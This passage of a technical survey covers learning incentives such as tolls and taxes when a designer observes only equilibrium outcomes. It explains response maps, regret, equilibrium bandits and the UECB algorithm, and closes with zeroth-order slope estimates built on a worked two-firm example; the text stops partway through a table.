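# Learning incentives online when only equilibrium outcomes are observed

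## Setting incentives when only the equilibrium is observed

Incentive design is the study of how an authority can use taxes, tolls, payments or rules to steer self-interested people towards an outcome that is good for the group. A standard example is a city's road authority setting tolls. Each driver picks the quickest route and ignores the delay this adds to other people's trips, so traffic can be slower for everyone than it needs to be. Tolls can correct this, but the authority does not know how quickly each road slows down as it fills, or what drivers would pay to save ten minutes, so it cannot calculate the right tolls in advance. It has to try some tolls, wait for drivers to adjust, measure the traffic, and try again.

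Roth, Ullman and Wu (2015) pose nearly this problem in *Watch and Learn*. An authority sets a toll on each road, observes the resulting traffic flow and average travel time, and tries to find near-optimal tolls in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

In the general version of this loop, a designer issues an incentive p. The agents react to it and to one another until they settle at a combination of actions x\*(p). The designer observes something about x\*(p) and revises p, but never chooses the actions directly. The incentive may be one number or a list with an entry for each road or agent. The literature also calls the designer a planner, principal, leader or manager.

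### Where the problem comes from

The oldest idea used here is the leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, which entered economics in the 1930s. A leader commits to a choice, and a follower then makes the best response to it. Zheng, Basar and Cruz (1984) trace the game from von Stackelberg's static problems to the dynamic versions that control theorists built later.

Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981), in *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, pointed out that the leader is whoever announces a strategy first, even if the follower acts first. The leader can announce a rule, let the follower act, and then respond as the rule prescribes. With a tax, for example, the government sets the rate, the taxpayer makes a decision, and the government then collects what is owed. The leader could threaten a ruinous penalty for every action except the one it wants, but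 Ho and colleagues noted that carrying out the threat may hurt the leader too, so nobody would believe it. They looked for gentler rules, in which the leader's action shifts in proportion to how far the follower departs from the leader's ideal, and worked out conditions under which the follower does best by choosing that ideal.

Luh, Olsder and Ho (1982) named this approach in *A control-theoretic view on incentives*. An early application, *Load Adaptive Pricing* (1982), analyses electricity tariffs under which a utility sells power at real-time rates and supply and demand respond to each other. Ting (1984), in *Adaptive Incentive Controls for Stackelberg Games with Unknown Cost Functionals*, took up the case in which the costs are unknown, so the question is about four decades old.

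Optimisation researchers write incentive design with the same structure, as a mathematical program with equilibrium constraints, which minimises the designer's cost over incentives and actions together, subject to the actions forming an equilibrium under the incentives. In *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives*, Liu, Li and colleagues describe such programs as well known to be intractable, since even a first derivative requires knowing how the equilibrium shifts as the incentives change.

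These fields differ mostly in what they assume the designer knows at the start. According to *A Perspective on Incentive Design* (Ratliff, Dong and colleagues, 2018), economists typically assume the designer has a probability distribution over the agents' preferences, and control theorists assume it has a model of the dynamics, either fully known or known except for some parameters. Machine-learning researchers assume almost nothing, so their guarantees are often very conservative.

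### Equilibrium and the response map

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no agent gains by deviating alone. If agent i has cost cᵢ, then x\* is an equilibrium when cᵢ(x\*) ≤ cᵢ(xᵢ, x\*₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative action xᵢ, where x\*₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions. In road traffic, a single driver has a negligible effect on travel times, and the corresponding concept is a Wardrop equilibrium. For drivers with the same origin and destination, all routes in use then have the same cost, and no unused route has a lower cost.

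A small game with two agents makes the definitions concrete. Suppose two firms share a facility, and firm i chooses an amount of use xᵢ between 0 and 2. Firm 1 has cost x₁² + x₁x₂ − 3x₁ + p₁x₁, and firm 2 has the mirror image. The product x₁x₂ is crowding, and pᵢ is a charge per unit of use: a tax when positive, a subsidy when negative. Differentiating each cost in the firm's own action gives the marginal costs

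2x₁ + x₂ − 3 + p₁ and x₁ + 2x₂ − 3 + p₂.

At an equilibrium away from the limits 0 and 2, both are zero. Solving the two equations gives

x₁\*(p) = 1 − (2p₁ − p₂)/3 and x₂\*(p) = 1 − (2p₂ − p₁)/3.

This function from incentives to equilibria is called the response map. Without taxes, both agents play 1. A tax of 0.3 on agent 1 alone lowers that agent's use by 0.2, which makes the facility less crowded and so raises agent 2's use by 0.1.

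A response map makes sense only if each incentive leads to one equilibrium. Most of the theory secures this by assuming that the game is strongly monotone. Write G(x) for the list of the agents' marginal costs. The game is strongly monotone if there is a number μ > 0 such that

(G(y) − G(x)) · (y − x) ≥ μ‖y − x‖²

for all combinations of actions x and y. For a single agent, this means marginal cost rises at a rate of at least μ. With several agents it also limits how strongly they can affect one another relative to how strongly each one's own action affects its own marginal cost. In the running example the effects form the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose eigenvalues are 1 and 3, so the condition holds with μ = 1. If the coefficient on the other agent's action were 3 instead of 1, the condition would fail, and the untaxed game would have three equilibria: (0.6, 0.6), (1.5, 0) and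 (0, 1.5).

Chandak, Bistritz and Bambos (2024), in *Learning to Control Unknown Strongly Monotone Games*, rely on two consequences of strong monotonicity. First, a per-unit charge adds only a constant to each marginal cost, so the game stays strongly monotone and its equilibrium stays unique whatever the designer charges. Second, if the charges stay fixed, agents converge to that equilibrium through gradient play, in which each agent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers its own cost. The agents don't need to know each other's costs.

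The condition also limits how strongly the agents can react to a change in taxes. At equilibria away from the limits, the untaxed marginal costs equal −p. Putting two such equilibria, x and x′ under incentives p and p′, into the inequality gives −(p′ − p) · (x′ − x) ≥ μ‖x′ − x‖². So taxes and actions move in opposite directions overall, though one agent's action may rise, and the actions move by at most 1/μ times the change in the taxes. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026) prove both properties for general strongly monotone games with smooth costs in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*.

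### The designer's objective

Let the social cost in the example be Φ(x) = (x₁ − 0.5)² + (x₂ − 0.5)², so the designer would like each agent to use half a unit. The untaxed outcome (1, 1) costs 0.5. Since the designer controls p and not x, the function it has to minimise is the composite

F(p) = Φ(x\*(p)).

The best tax is easy to calculate when the agents' costs are known. At the target (0.5, 0.5), agent 1's marginal cost is 1 + 0.5 − 3 + p₁, which is zero exactly when p₁ = 1.5, and by symmetry p₂ = 1.5. Taxing each agent at 1.5 is therefore best, and it reduces the social cost to zero. In general, each agent's tax should be the negative of its untaxed marginal cost at the target.

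The designer has to introduce both taxes at the same time. If the designer taxes agent 1 at the correct 1.5 but doesn't tax agent 2, the agents settle at (0, 1.5), where the social cost is 1.25, two and a half times what it is with no taxes.

Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, show that using a flat charge per unit sacrifices little. They compare convex payment rules that depend only on the agent's own action and induce the target action with the intended payment. Among these rules, a per-unit charge plus a fixed amount charges the agent the least at every possible action.

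Without the agents' costs, the natural way to improve p is to follow the slope of F. By the chain rule,

∇F(p) = Dx\*(p)ᵀ ∇Φ(x\*(p)),

where Dx\*(p) is the matrix of sensitivities, whose entries give the change in each agent's action per unit change in each tax. This total derivative has the name hypergradient. With no taxes in the example, ∇Φ is (1, 1), the matrix has rows (−2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, −2/3), and the slope is −1/3 for each tax: raising either one a little helps. A designer who knows Φ and sees the actions can compute ∇Φ. The matrix depends on the agents' private costs, and it is the missing piece.

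There is a further obstacle, which would remain even if the slope were available. F can fail to be convex although Φ is convex, and then following the slope downhill can end somewhere other than the best incentive. With one tax and one action, the second derivative is

F″ = Φ″(x\*) · (x\*′)² + Φ′(x\*) · x\*″.

The first term is never negative when Φ is convex. The second depends on how the response bends, and it can have either sign.

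In the running example, the response is linear away from the limits, so F is convex there, but it stops being convex once the response reaches a limit. As both taxes rise together from zero, the social cost falls from 0.5 to 0 at a tax of 1.5, then climbs back to 0.5 at a tax of 3, where both agents have stopped using the facility. It stays at 0.5 for every higher tax, and no convex function rises and then levels off. A designer who starts at a tax of 5 and tries slightly higher and lower values sees no change in the social cost. Vasileiou and colleagues keep their social-gradient method out of such flat regions by assuming that the designer starts from an incentive whose equilibrium lies away from the limits.

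Roth and colleagues give an example without edges. A buyer who values x units of a good at √x and pays a price p per unit buys x\*(p) = 1/(4p²) units. A seller with a production cost of 1 per unit then earns 1/(4p) − 1/(4p²), which is concave for prices below 3 and convex above. As a function of the quantity sold, the same profit is √x/2 − x, which is concave everywhere, so the problem looks hard only because of the choice of variable. Both versions peak at a price of 2, where the seller sells 1/16 of a unit.

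They also construct a road network in which average travel time is not convex in the tolls. The network has two parallel shortcuts, one slightly slower than the other. With no tolls, everybody takes the faster shortcut and travels for 0.8 units of time. High tolls on both shortcuts keep everybody off them, and the average falls to 0.7. But if the authority charges only one hundredth of those tolls, drivers move to the slower shortcut because its toll is smaller, and average travel time rises above 0.8.

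Chandak and colleagues, in the paper on strongly monotone games, say that optimising performance at the equilibrium is intractable in general, and they instead aim for linear targets on the agents' actions. Liu and colleagues assume that F is strongly convex, separately from their conditions on the game. They say their method can still reach a local minimum without this assumption. Results that rely on strong convexity are only as useful as the assumption is plausible, and a designer who does not know the response map cannot check it directly.

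### What the designer sees

Methods differ in what the designer must observe. Under value feedback, the designer sees only a number, usually noisy, that measures how good the outcome was. Under response feedback, the designer sees the equilibrium actions themselves, or totals such as the traffic on each road.

In the two-agent game with no taxes, value feedback is the number 0.5. The pairs (1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0) all produce this value, so the designer cannot tell whether to tax or subsidise, or whom. Response feedback is the pair (1, 1), which the designer can compare with the target to see that both agents use too much. The designer can also learn about the agents' costs from a settled response, because each agent's untaxed marginal cost at that point must equal −pᵢ. *Adaptive Incentive Design* (Ratliff and Fiez, 2018) uses this equation to estimate the costs from one round to the next.

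Response feedback does not have to reveal what individuals do. In the game-control method of Chandak and colleagues, the manager sees only how far certain weighted totals are from their targets, which the paper presents as a gain in privacy. Response feedback is also not always enough to compute the value. In the road-pricing problem of Roth and colleagues, the authority does not know the delay functions, so it cannot compute travel time from traffic counts and has to measure travel time as well.

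The designer may observe the agents before they have settled. Ratliff and Fiez treat both the case where each observation is a Nash equilibrium and the case where the agents are still adjusting by some short-sighted update rule.

Confusing the two can lead the designer to choose a bad tax. Suppose the agents of the running example start at (1, 1) and follow gradient play, each lowering its action every round by 0.1 times its marginal cost. After one round under an equal tax p, each agent is at 1 − 0.1p. A designer who takes this for the equilibrium will conclude that a tax of 5 is ideal, since it puts both agents at 0.5. If that tax stays in place, both agents end up at zero use, with a social cost of 0.5, which is no better than with no tax. The designer is then on the flat part of F, where small experiments with the tax have no effect.

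The designer can either wait before reading the outcome or change incentives so slowly that the agents stay close to equilibrium. Vasileiou and colleagues use the second approach, a two-timescale method, in their social-gradient paper. The designer there does not need to know how the agents learn, provided that their learning would lead to the equilibrium under any fixed incentive.

### Regret, and an unusual kind of bandit problem

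Learning costs something, because the designer experiments on the system it is trying to run. Regret measures the bill. It is the total loss over all rounds compared with using the best incentive p\* from the start:

R(T) = Σₜ [Φ(xₜ) − F(p\*)], summed over rounds t = 1 to T.

In the example, a designer who never taxes loses 0.5 every round, so its regret after T rounds is 0.5T. Suppose another designer spends 20 rounds on experiments with an average social cost of 0.8, then holds the tax at 1.5 with the agents settled. Its regret stays at 16, which is lower than the first designer's after round 32. Those 20 rounds are exploration, in which the designer issues incentives to learn from them even though they are not its current best guess. A method learns successfully if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round goes to zero. Definitions of regret vary between papers.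 Vasileiou and colleagues add up squared gaps in social cost in their no-regret framework, which gives small errors very little weight, so their rates are not directly comparable with rates for the plain sum.

The standard model of learning under regret is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. A player faces several machines with unknown average payouts, pulls one arm per round, and sees only what that arm pays. The player must balance earning money now from the arm that looks best so far against trying other arms that may be better. In the stochastic version, each arm's payouts are independent draws from a fixed distribution. In the adversarial version, the payouts can be any sequence, and the player's benchmark is the single arm that would have done best on that sequence.

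Incentives resemble the arms of a bandit, but the payoff of an incentive depends on how other people react to it. Chandak, Bistritz and Bambos (2023) model this in *Equilibrium Bandits* as a system whose hidden state drifts towards a different equilibrium for each action of the designer, who sees only a noisy reward. The reward in each round therefore depends on both the current incentive and the state that earlier incentives have produced. Standard stochastic bandit algorithms treat rewards as independent over time, and *Equilibrium Bandits* proves that the best known of them, the upper confidence bound algorithm, suffers regret proportional to T in this setting.

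Adversarial algorithms fail for a different reason, which the paper illustrates with an epidemic. Their benchmark takes the sequence of states as given, so a government would compare its policy with the best alternative for the infection numbers that occurred, ignoring that an earlier lockdown could have changed them. A designer cares about regret relative to the equilibrium that the best policy would have produced. If the system reached equilibrium instantly, equilibrium bandits would reduce to ordinary stochastic bandits. How much harder they are depends on the convergence time τ_c, the number of rounds it takes for the distance from equilibrium to shrink by a fixed factor.

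## Choosing among a few incentive schemes while the system settles

A designer often has to choose from a short list of fixed schemes. A city, for example, might be deciding between a flat toll, a rush-hour toll, and a rule that lets cars with odd and even number plates drive on alternate days. With a tax that can take any value, the designer can make changes so small that the agents stay close to equilibrium, as two-timescale methods do. Switching between fixed schemes is an abrupt change, and the agents need time to settle again afterwards. If the designer switches every round, it never observes any scheme at its equilibrium, but always waiting for full convergence means spending long stretches on bad schemes.

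### The equilibrium bandit model

In *Equilibrium Bandits*, Chandak and colleagues number the schemes 1 to K. The system has a hidden state z, which could be the list of all agents' actions, or the share of infected people in each town. In round t the designer picks a scheme aₜ and receives value feedback

yₜ = f(aₜ, zₜ) + noise,

and the state then moves to zₜ₊₁ = g(aₜ, zₜ). The designer knows neither f nor g. The paper works with rewards between 0 and 1, so a high number is good; a designer who starts from a social cost can flip its sign and rescale it.

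The central assumption concerns how the system settles. Each scheme a has a single equilibrium z\*ₐ, and every round under that scheme brings the state closer to it by at least a fixed factor:

‖zₜ₊₁ − z\*ₐ‖ ≤ e^(−1/τ_c) ‖zₜ − z\*ₐ‖.

After τ_c rounds, the distance is at most 37% of what it was, and after 3τ_c rounds, at most 5%. The same τ_c has to hold for all schemes, so the slowest scheme to settle determines it. Moving the state by some distance must also change the reward by at most L times that distance, where L is the Lipschitz constant. The paper scales the state so that no two states are more than 1 apart.

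Strongly monotone games meet these conditions if the agents follow gradient play with small enough steps. *Learning to Control Unknown Multi-Agent Systems*, a talk by Chandak on this work, gives the formula e^(−1/τ_c) = √(1 − 2μη + L_G²η²), where η is the agents' step size, μ is the strong monotonicity constant and L_G limits how fast the marginal costs change. The resulting τ_c is a safe upper bound, but it can be well above the true value. For the two-firm game with steps of 0.1, μ is 1 and L_G is 3, so the bound is about 17 rounds. The true figure is about 9.5, because the slowest-shrinking part of the distance to equilibrium falls by 10% a round.

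Regret compares the designer's rewards, counted from round 1, with the equilibrium reward of the best scheme. Even a designer who uses the best scheme in every round can have regret, because the reward may start out lower than at equilibrium. That regret is at most Lτ_c. The gap Δₐ of a scheme is how far its equilibrium reward lies below that of the best scheme.

### Why the standard algorithms fail

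The upper confidence bound algorithm, UCB, keeps an average reward for each scheme, adds a margin that shrinks the more the scheme is used, and picks the scheme with the highest total. Chandak and colleagues construct two schemes on which it fails. The state is a single number z, and the reward is z², without rescaling. Scheme 1 settles at −1, where it earns 1, and scheme 2 settles at 1.5, where it earns 2.25. The system starts at 0.5. One round of scheme 1 moves it to −0.5, and one round of scheme 2 moves it back. The reward is 0.25 at both points, so the averages stay equal and UCB keeps picking the scheme it has used less, alternating forever. Two rounds of scheme 2 in a row would have brought the system to 1.5. Because UCB earns 0.25 per round instead of 2.25, its regret grows by 2 every round.

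UCB can also fail without alternating. *Dynamical Linear Bandits* (Mussi, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) simulates an advertiser dividing a budget of 1.5 among three platforms, with at most 1 on each. A unit spent on one platform earned nothing at first but 0.56 in the long run, by building awareness. A unit spent on another earned 0.5 immediately. Over a million rounds, the version of UCB for linear rewards spent the full unit on the platform with the immediate return. It earned 0.78 a round, when 0.81 was possible. This small loss continues indefinitely, even though the system settles almost at once.

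EXP3, the best-known algorithm for adversarial bandits, picks arms at random and shifts probability towards those with high estimated rewards. Its guarantee bounds adversarial regret, which is calculated with the states held fixed. This doesn't help in the two-scheme example, where the reward depends only on the state, so both schemes would have earned the same in every round. Any sequence of choices, even alternating forever, has zero adversarial regret, and EXP3's reward estimates are the same for both schemes on average.

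*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) identifies the same fault of adversarial regret in every setting where the environment reacts to earlier choices. An algorithm can achieve low adversarial regret by finding an action that makes every later option equally bad and repeating it. The paper proposes policy regret, which compares the player's loss with the loss from playing one action throughout, when the environment reacts to that action. Equilibrium regret follows the same idea, except that its benchmark assumes the system is already at equilibrium in round 1.

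Policy regret is much harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against every reactive environment, because the first action might determine all later losses. If losses depend only on the last m rounds, a bandit algorithm can hold each choice for a block of b rounds and treat the block's average loss as a single observation. If the algorithm's ordinary regret grows like √T, learning from T/b blocks adds about √(Tb) to the policy regret, and leftover effects from earlier blocks add about Tm/b. Blocks of about T^(1/3) rounds balance these two terms and give policy regret of order T^(2/3).

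In an equilibrium bandit, the effect of past schemes never disappears completely, but it fades at a known rate. No single mistake is irreversible, and the designer can calculate how much past schemes still affect the current reward. Chandak and colleagues note that general methods for drifting rewards would achieve regret of order T^(2/3) at best here. Their own algorithm makes use of the fading and achieves much lower regret.

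### Holding a scheme long enough

A designer can try each scheme for a fixed number of rounds, compare the last rewards, and keep the scheme with the highest. Chandak and colleagues call this the default in many real settings. It works if each trial is long enough, but the required length depends on the gap between the schemes, which the designer doesn't know.

Their alternative is the upper equilibrium confidence bound algorithm (UECB), which is easiest to explain without noise. After ℓ consecutive rounds of a scheme, the state is within e^(−ℓ/τ_c) of that scheme's equilibrium, so the latest reward is within L·e^(−ℓ/τ_c) of the equilibrium reward. The latest reward plus this amount is therefore an upper bound on the equilibrium reward. The designer picks the scheme with the highest bound and keeps it for several rounds, called an epoch. Each time a scheme is picked again, its epoch is longer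 by a constant factor.

Suppose τ_c = 10, L = 1 and a bad scheme has a gap of 0.2. Its latest reward can be above its equilibrium reward by at most exp(−ℓ/10), and the bound adds the same amount again, so the bound is at most 2·exp(−ℓ/10) above the equilibrium reward. Once that excess is below 0.2, the bound is lower than the best scheme's equilibrium reward, and the designer will not return to the bad scheme. This requires ℓ > 10·ln(10) ≈ 23.03, so 24 consecutive rounds are enough. A gap of 0.5 needs 14 rounds and a gap of 0.02 needs 47. Making the gap ten times smaller adds only 23 rounds because the settling error falls exponentially.

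Early epochs may be too short to rule out the bad scheme, so the designer may spend more than 24 rounds on it in total. If the epochs last 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 rounds, only the last is certain to be long enough, and the designer spends at most 62 rounds on the scheme.

A designer who knew the gap would do better with fixed trials of 24 rounds, which involve less switching. A designer who doesn't know it can lose reward by making trials too short or too long. Trials of 10 rounds leave each reward up to 0.37 away from its equilibrium value, which is enough to rank the two schemes in the wrong order. Choosing the wrong one loses 0.2 a round from then on, or 20,000 over 100,000 rounds. Trials of 200 rounds are safe for almost any gap, but they run some schemes for 200 rounds when 14 would have been enough to rule them out.

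### Separating noise from distance

The last reward of an epoch best represents equilibrium, but when the feedback is noisy it is too unreliable to use alone, so the designer has to average several rewards. Including rewards from early in the epoch reduces the noise but makes the estimate less representative of equilibrium, because the state still reflects the previous scheme. UECB averages the rewards from the second half of the epoch. Any other constant fraction gives a regret bound of the same order.

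The full algorithm repeats four steps, after one short epoch for each scheme:

1. Pick the scheme with the highest upper bound.
2. Hold it for ℓ rounds, where ℓ grows exponentially with the number of epochs the scheme has had. In the talk's simplified version, the lengths are e, e², e³ and so on.
3. Average the rewards from the last ℓ/2 rounds, ignoring all earlier data on the scheme.
4. Set the scheme's new upper bound to this average plus a settling term and a noise term.

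The settling term is (2/ℓ) · L · exp(−(1 + ℓ/2)/τ_c) / (1 − exp(−1/τ_c)), which is the largest average distance between the rewards in the second half and the equilibrium reward. The noise term is √((4σ²/ℓ) · log(2t³)), where σ measures the noise and t is the number of rounds so far. It has the same form as the margin in ordinary UCB. With both terms added, the bound is at least the true equilibrium reward with probability 1 − 1/t³ or more.

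With τ_c = 10, L = 1, σ = 0.1 and t = 1,000, the two terms take these values:

| Epoch length ℓ | Settling term | Noise term |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 32 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 128 | 0.0002 | 0.08 |

In short epochs, most of the uncertainty comes from agents that haven't settled. After a few multiples of τ_c, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from noise, which falls only with the square root of the epoch length. In the proof, a bad scheme counts as identified only when both terms are below a quarter of the gap. For a gap of 0.2, this takes at most 74 rounds for the settling term and 343 for the noise term. If the noise were ten times smaller, 4 rounds would be enough for the noise term, and settling would determine the epoch length.

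### What waiting and switching cost

Chandak and colleagues prove that the expected regret of UECB is

O(log T + τ_c log τ_c + τ_c log log T),

where the notation leaves out constants, the gaps and the noise level. The log T part is the price of noise, and ordinary stochastic bandits have it too. Telling a bad scheme from the best one takes about σ² log(T)/Δₐ² rounds, and each of them loses Δₐ, for a total of σ² log(T)/Δₐ.

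The terms with τ_c come mostly from switching schemes. Each time the designer switches, the system has to settle again, which adds a loss of up to Lτ_c. The number of switches is at most twice the number of epochs spent on bad schemes. Because epoch lengths grow exponentially, the number of epochs is only logarithmic in the number of rounds needed. The τ_c log(1/Δₐ) rounds needed for settling therefore take about log τ_c epochs, and the log T rounds needed for noise take about log log T epochs. Multiplying these counts by τ_c gives the two remaining terms of the bound.

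This is also why the epochs grow exponentially. If they grew only linearly, the bound on rounds wasted on a bad scheme in the noiseless case would go from τ_c log(1/Δₐ) to (τ_c log(1/Δₐ))². Growth faster than exponential would not change the order of the bound, but in practice it wastes time on bad schemes.

Chandak and colleagues show that any algorithm that does well on every problem of this type must, on some of them, incur regret of at least order log(T)/Δₐ + τ_cΔₐ log(1/Δₐ). The first term carries over from stochastic bandits. For the second, they build two schemes whose rewards are identical for the first τ_c log(1/Δₐ) rounds, so no algorithm can tell which is better before then. They describe UECB as optimal up to logarithmic factors in τ_c. In the noiseless case, though, the lower bound goes to zero as the gap shrinks, while the regret UECB incurs from switching does not, so the two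 bounds are far apart for nearly equal schemes.

How much this matters depends on T/τ_c, roughly the number of times the system can settle in time T. If τ_c is about √T, the regret is of order √T log T. A road network that takes three months to adjust to a toll can settle only 40 times in ten years, so the τ_c terms in the bound will probably dominate.

### Two simulations

Chandak and colleagues tested UECB on an epidemic and on a resource game, averaging the results over 100 random runs of each. The epidemic model has 10 connected communities, and people who recover can catch the disease again. The designer is a government that chooses among 4 policies, each with its own infection rate and pattern of contacts. It sees only a total cost, which combines the policy's operating cost and the damage to health.

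The government in the simulation did not know the contact patterns. It assumed that each community's contact weights add up to at least 1, when the true sums were between 3 and 5, so its estimate of the settling time was too long. (The paper also says the government assumed infection rates of at least 0.05, but it lists the actual rates as 0.011 to 0.014, so one of these figures must be a misprint.) Without noise, fixed-length trials that were too short led to the wrong policy, and regret kept growing. Long trials found the right policy but led to more regret than UECB. With noise, UECB's regret levelled off, while the regret of UCB, EXP3 and REXP3 (a variant of EXP3 for changing rewards) did not.

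In the resource game, modelled on an electricity grid, 1,000 players divide their use among 10 resources. Each scheme limits every player to a random subset of the resources, and the designer wants to maximize the players' total utility. This designer had more information because it could see the players' actions, knew their step size, and had bounds on the other constants. The results were similar.

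Both simulations satisfy the contraction assumption by construction. They show that the algorithm works with loose bounds and a realistic number of rounds, but simulations of this kind cannot show whether real drivers or electricity customers settle at a steady rate that anyone could bound in advance.

### Not knowing how fast the system settles

UECB needs τ_c and L as inputs. Chandak and colleagues argue that a bound on τ_c is much easier to obtain than the full dynamics. They leave learning both constants during play to future work.

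Overestimating τ_c is safe but slows learning. In the noiseless example, a designer who believes that τ_c is 20 when it is 10 adds too large a margin, exp(−ℓ/20), to the latest reward, and may need 36 rounds instead of 24 to rule out the bad scheme. Underestimating τ_c can make the designer reject the best scheme permanently. Suppose the designer believes that τ_c is 5. The best scheme will earn 0.8 at equilibrium, but after 16 rounds it is still climbing and earns only 0.60. The designer thinks it can improve by at most 0.04 and sets the bound at 0.64, whereas the correct τ_c would give 0.80. A rival that has settled at 0.7 now looks better, so the designer chooses it and never switches back.

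Mussi and colleagues measured this sensitivity in a related model, where the hidden state follows linear dynamics and the reward is linear in the state and the action. Their algorithm also holds each action until the state has nearly settled, and it uses only the last reward. It needs an upper bound on ρ, the fraction of a disturbance that survives from one round to the next in the long run. In a test with 50 runs and a true ρ of 0.2, a bound of 0.4 raised the regret, as did bounds of 0.1 and 0.05, which are too low, but in all three cases regret still grew more slowly than T. Regret became almost proportional to T only when they set the bound to zero, which amounts to ignoring the dynamics. This is encouraging, but a ρ of 0.2 corresponds to a τ_c of about 0.6 rounds, so the test provides little evidence about a system that needs dozens of rounds.

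In that model, the designer needs some advance knowledge of the system. Mussi and colleagues prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order √T/√(1 − ρ) in some system. If the designer knows only that ρ is below 1, the system could settle so slowly that ρ is 1 − 1/T, and the lower bound is then proportional to T.

In *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs*, Hira, Boone and colleagues (2026) study arms whose hidden states change at random under fixed rules, where the player sees only rewards. Some arms show their true average only after n rounds in a row, and the player doesn't know n. They prove that without prior knowledge, any algorithm that switches rarely and learns the best arm in every case must have regret that grows faster than log T. The reason is that an arm that looks bad might have a tiny chance ε per round of entering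 a state that gives the maximum reward forever. Ruling this out takes about log(T)/ε rounds on the arm, and ε can be arbitrarily small.

The penalty can still be small. Hira and colleagues replace the unknown constant in the confidence margin with a function f(t) that grows as slowly as one likes, and keep playing each chosen arm until its total number of rounds has doubled. The regret is then of order f(T)² log T. With a known bound on how much an arm's starting state can matter, they recover log T. In practice, however, the margins are reliable only after f(t) exceeds the true constant, and nobody can say when that will be. Also, each arm in their model has its own state, while all of a designer's schemes act on the same population. Their result therefore makes it plausible, but does not prove, that UECB could do without a known τ_c with only a small increase in long-run regret.

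### Learning while the system is still moving

UECB discards the first half of every epoch. Choi, Sattar and colleagues (2026), in *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics*, use the data from the transition instead. In their model the designer's action u is a list of p numbers between −1 and 1, and the hidden state x follows

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + noise, with reward rₜ = uₜ · Cxₜ + noise.

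The designer knows none of the matrices A, B and C, but the effect of past actions dies out.

For the first H rounds, the designer sets every entry of u to +1 or −1 at random. It then regresses the rewards on products of the current action with recent ones to estimate how strongly an action taken one, two or more rounds ago changes the payoff of the current action. The number of past rounds to include grows like log T and is larger for slower systems. The designer doesn't need to wait for the system to settle between actions, because the regression separates their overlapping effects. In the remaining rounds, the designer plays the sequence of actions that would be best if the estimates were exact.

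Each round of exploration adds a constant amount of regret, for a total of about H. The estimation error is of order 1/√H and adds about T/√H over the remaining rounds. These two amounts are equal when H is about T^(2/3), so the regret is also of that order. The published bound is pT^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. This is much worse than log T (for a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and log T is about 14), but the designer here chooses from a far larger set of actions and has a more demanding benchmark.

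Finding the best sequence is NP-hard, so Choi and colleagues solve an easier relaxed problem and round the answer. On problems short enough to check every sequence, up to T = 16, the rounded answer came close to the true optimum. In 20 simulated runs on a larger problem, regret followed the T^(2/3) curve, while with a simpler heuristic for the same step it grew almost in proportion to T. The hidden state in that test kept at most 30% of a disturbance from one round to the next, so this system, too, settled quickly.

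The more important difference for incentive design is the benchmark. UECB is measured against the best single scheme held permanently, whereas Choi and colleagues use the best planned sequence, which may never settle and sometimes earns much more. Suppose the designer of the two-firm game wants tax revenue. Revenue is the tax times use, which matches the form of Choi and colleagues' reward apart from a term that depends only on the tax. The best constant tax is 1.5 on each firm, which brings in 1.5 a round at equilibrium. But because the firms adjust slowly, a tax of 10 every fifth round, with none in between, applies when each firm's use is about 0.76 units and brings in about 3.0 a round. This designer would have negative equilibrium regret. The higher revenue depends on firms reacting only to the current tax, and a firm that saw the pattern would cut its use just before each taxed round.

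## Estimating which way to move an incentive by small perturbations

A designer can try every scheme on a short list, but not every possible value of a tax. Since nearby taxes usually lead to similar outcomes, the designer can start from the current tax, test whether a slightly higher or lower one works better, and move in that direction. Under value feedback, the designer must find this direction using only measured social costs.

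### What the exact slope requires

The slope of F, or hypergradient, depends on the sensitivities Dx\*, which the designer doesn't know. Away from the limits, the agents' untaxed marginal costs at equilibrium satisfy G(x\*(p)) = −p. Differentiating this equation with respect to p gives

Dx\*(p) = −[DG(x\*(p))]⁻¹,

where DG is the matrix of changes in each agent's marginal cost per unit change in each agent's action. With 100 agents the matrix has 10,000 entries, all of them second derivatives of private costs.

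*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) bases the leader's learning rule on this total derivative, so the leader must either know the follower's second derivatives or get an unbiased estimate of the slope from another source. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) proposes inferring the follower's goals from its behaviour. This is hard because the inferred goals can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give a biased slope. When the designer can see the agents' actions, the social-gradient method of Vasileiou and colleagues avoids estimating the slope.

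Zeroth-order methods need only the value of F at a few points, which is what value feedback provides.

### Slopes from measured outcomes

In the running example with no taxes, the social cost is 0.5. If the designer taxes firm 1 at 0.3, the firms settle at (0.8, 1.1), where the social cost is 0.45. If it subsidises firm 1 by 0.3 instead, they settle at (1.2, 0.9), at a cost of 0.65. The estimated slope is

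(0.45 − 0.65) / 0.6 = −1/3,

which equals the true derivative. The match is exact because F is quadratic here. Comparing the tax of 0.3 only with no tax would give −1/6, half the true value, because F curves between the two points.

Doing this separately for each of d incentives takes 2d settled outcomes per update. The usual alternative is to change all the incentives at once in a random direction. The designer draws v, a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1, with every direction equally likely, and computes one of these estimates:

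- one-point: g = (d/δ) · F(p + δv) · v
- two-point: g = (d/δ) · [F(p + δv) − F(p)] · v

It then replaces p with p − γg, where γ is a step size. The one-point version goes back to Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan's *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (2005).

To see why this works, suppose the designer of the two-firm game sets δ = 0.3 and picks v from only four directions:

| Direction v | Social cost | One-point estimate | Two-point estimate |
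|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | (3.00, 0) | (−0.33, 0) |
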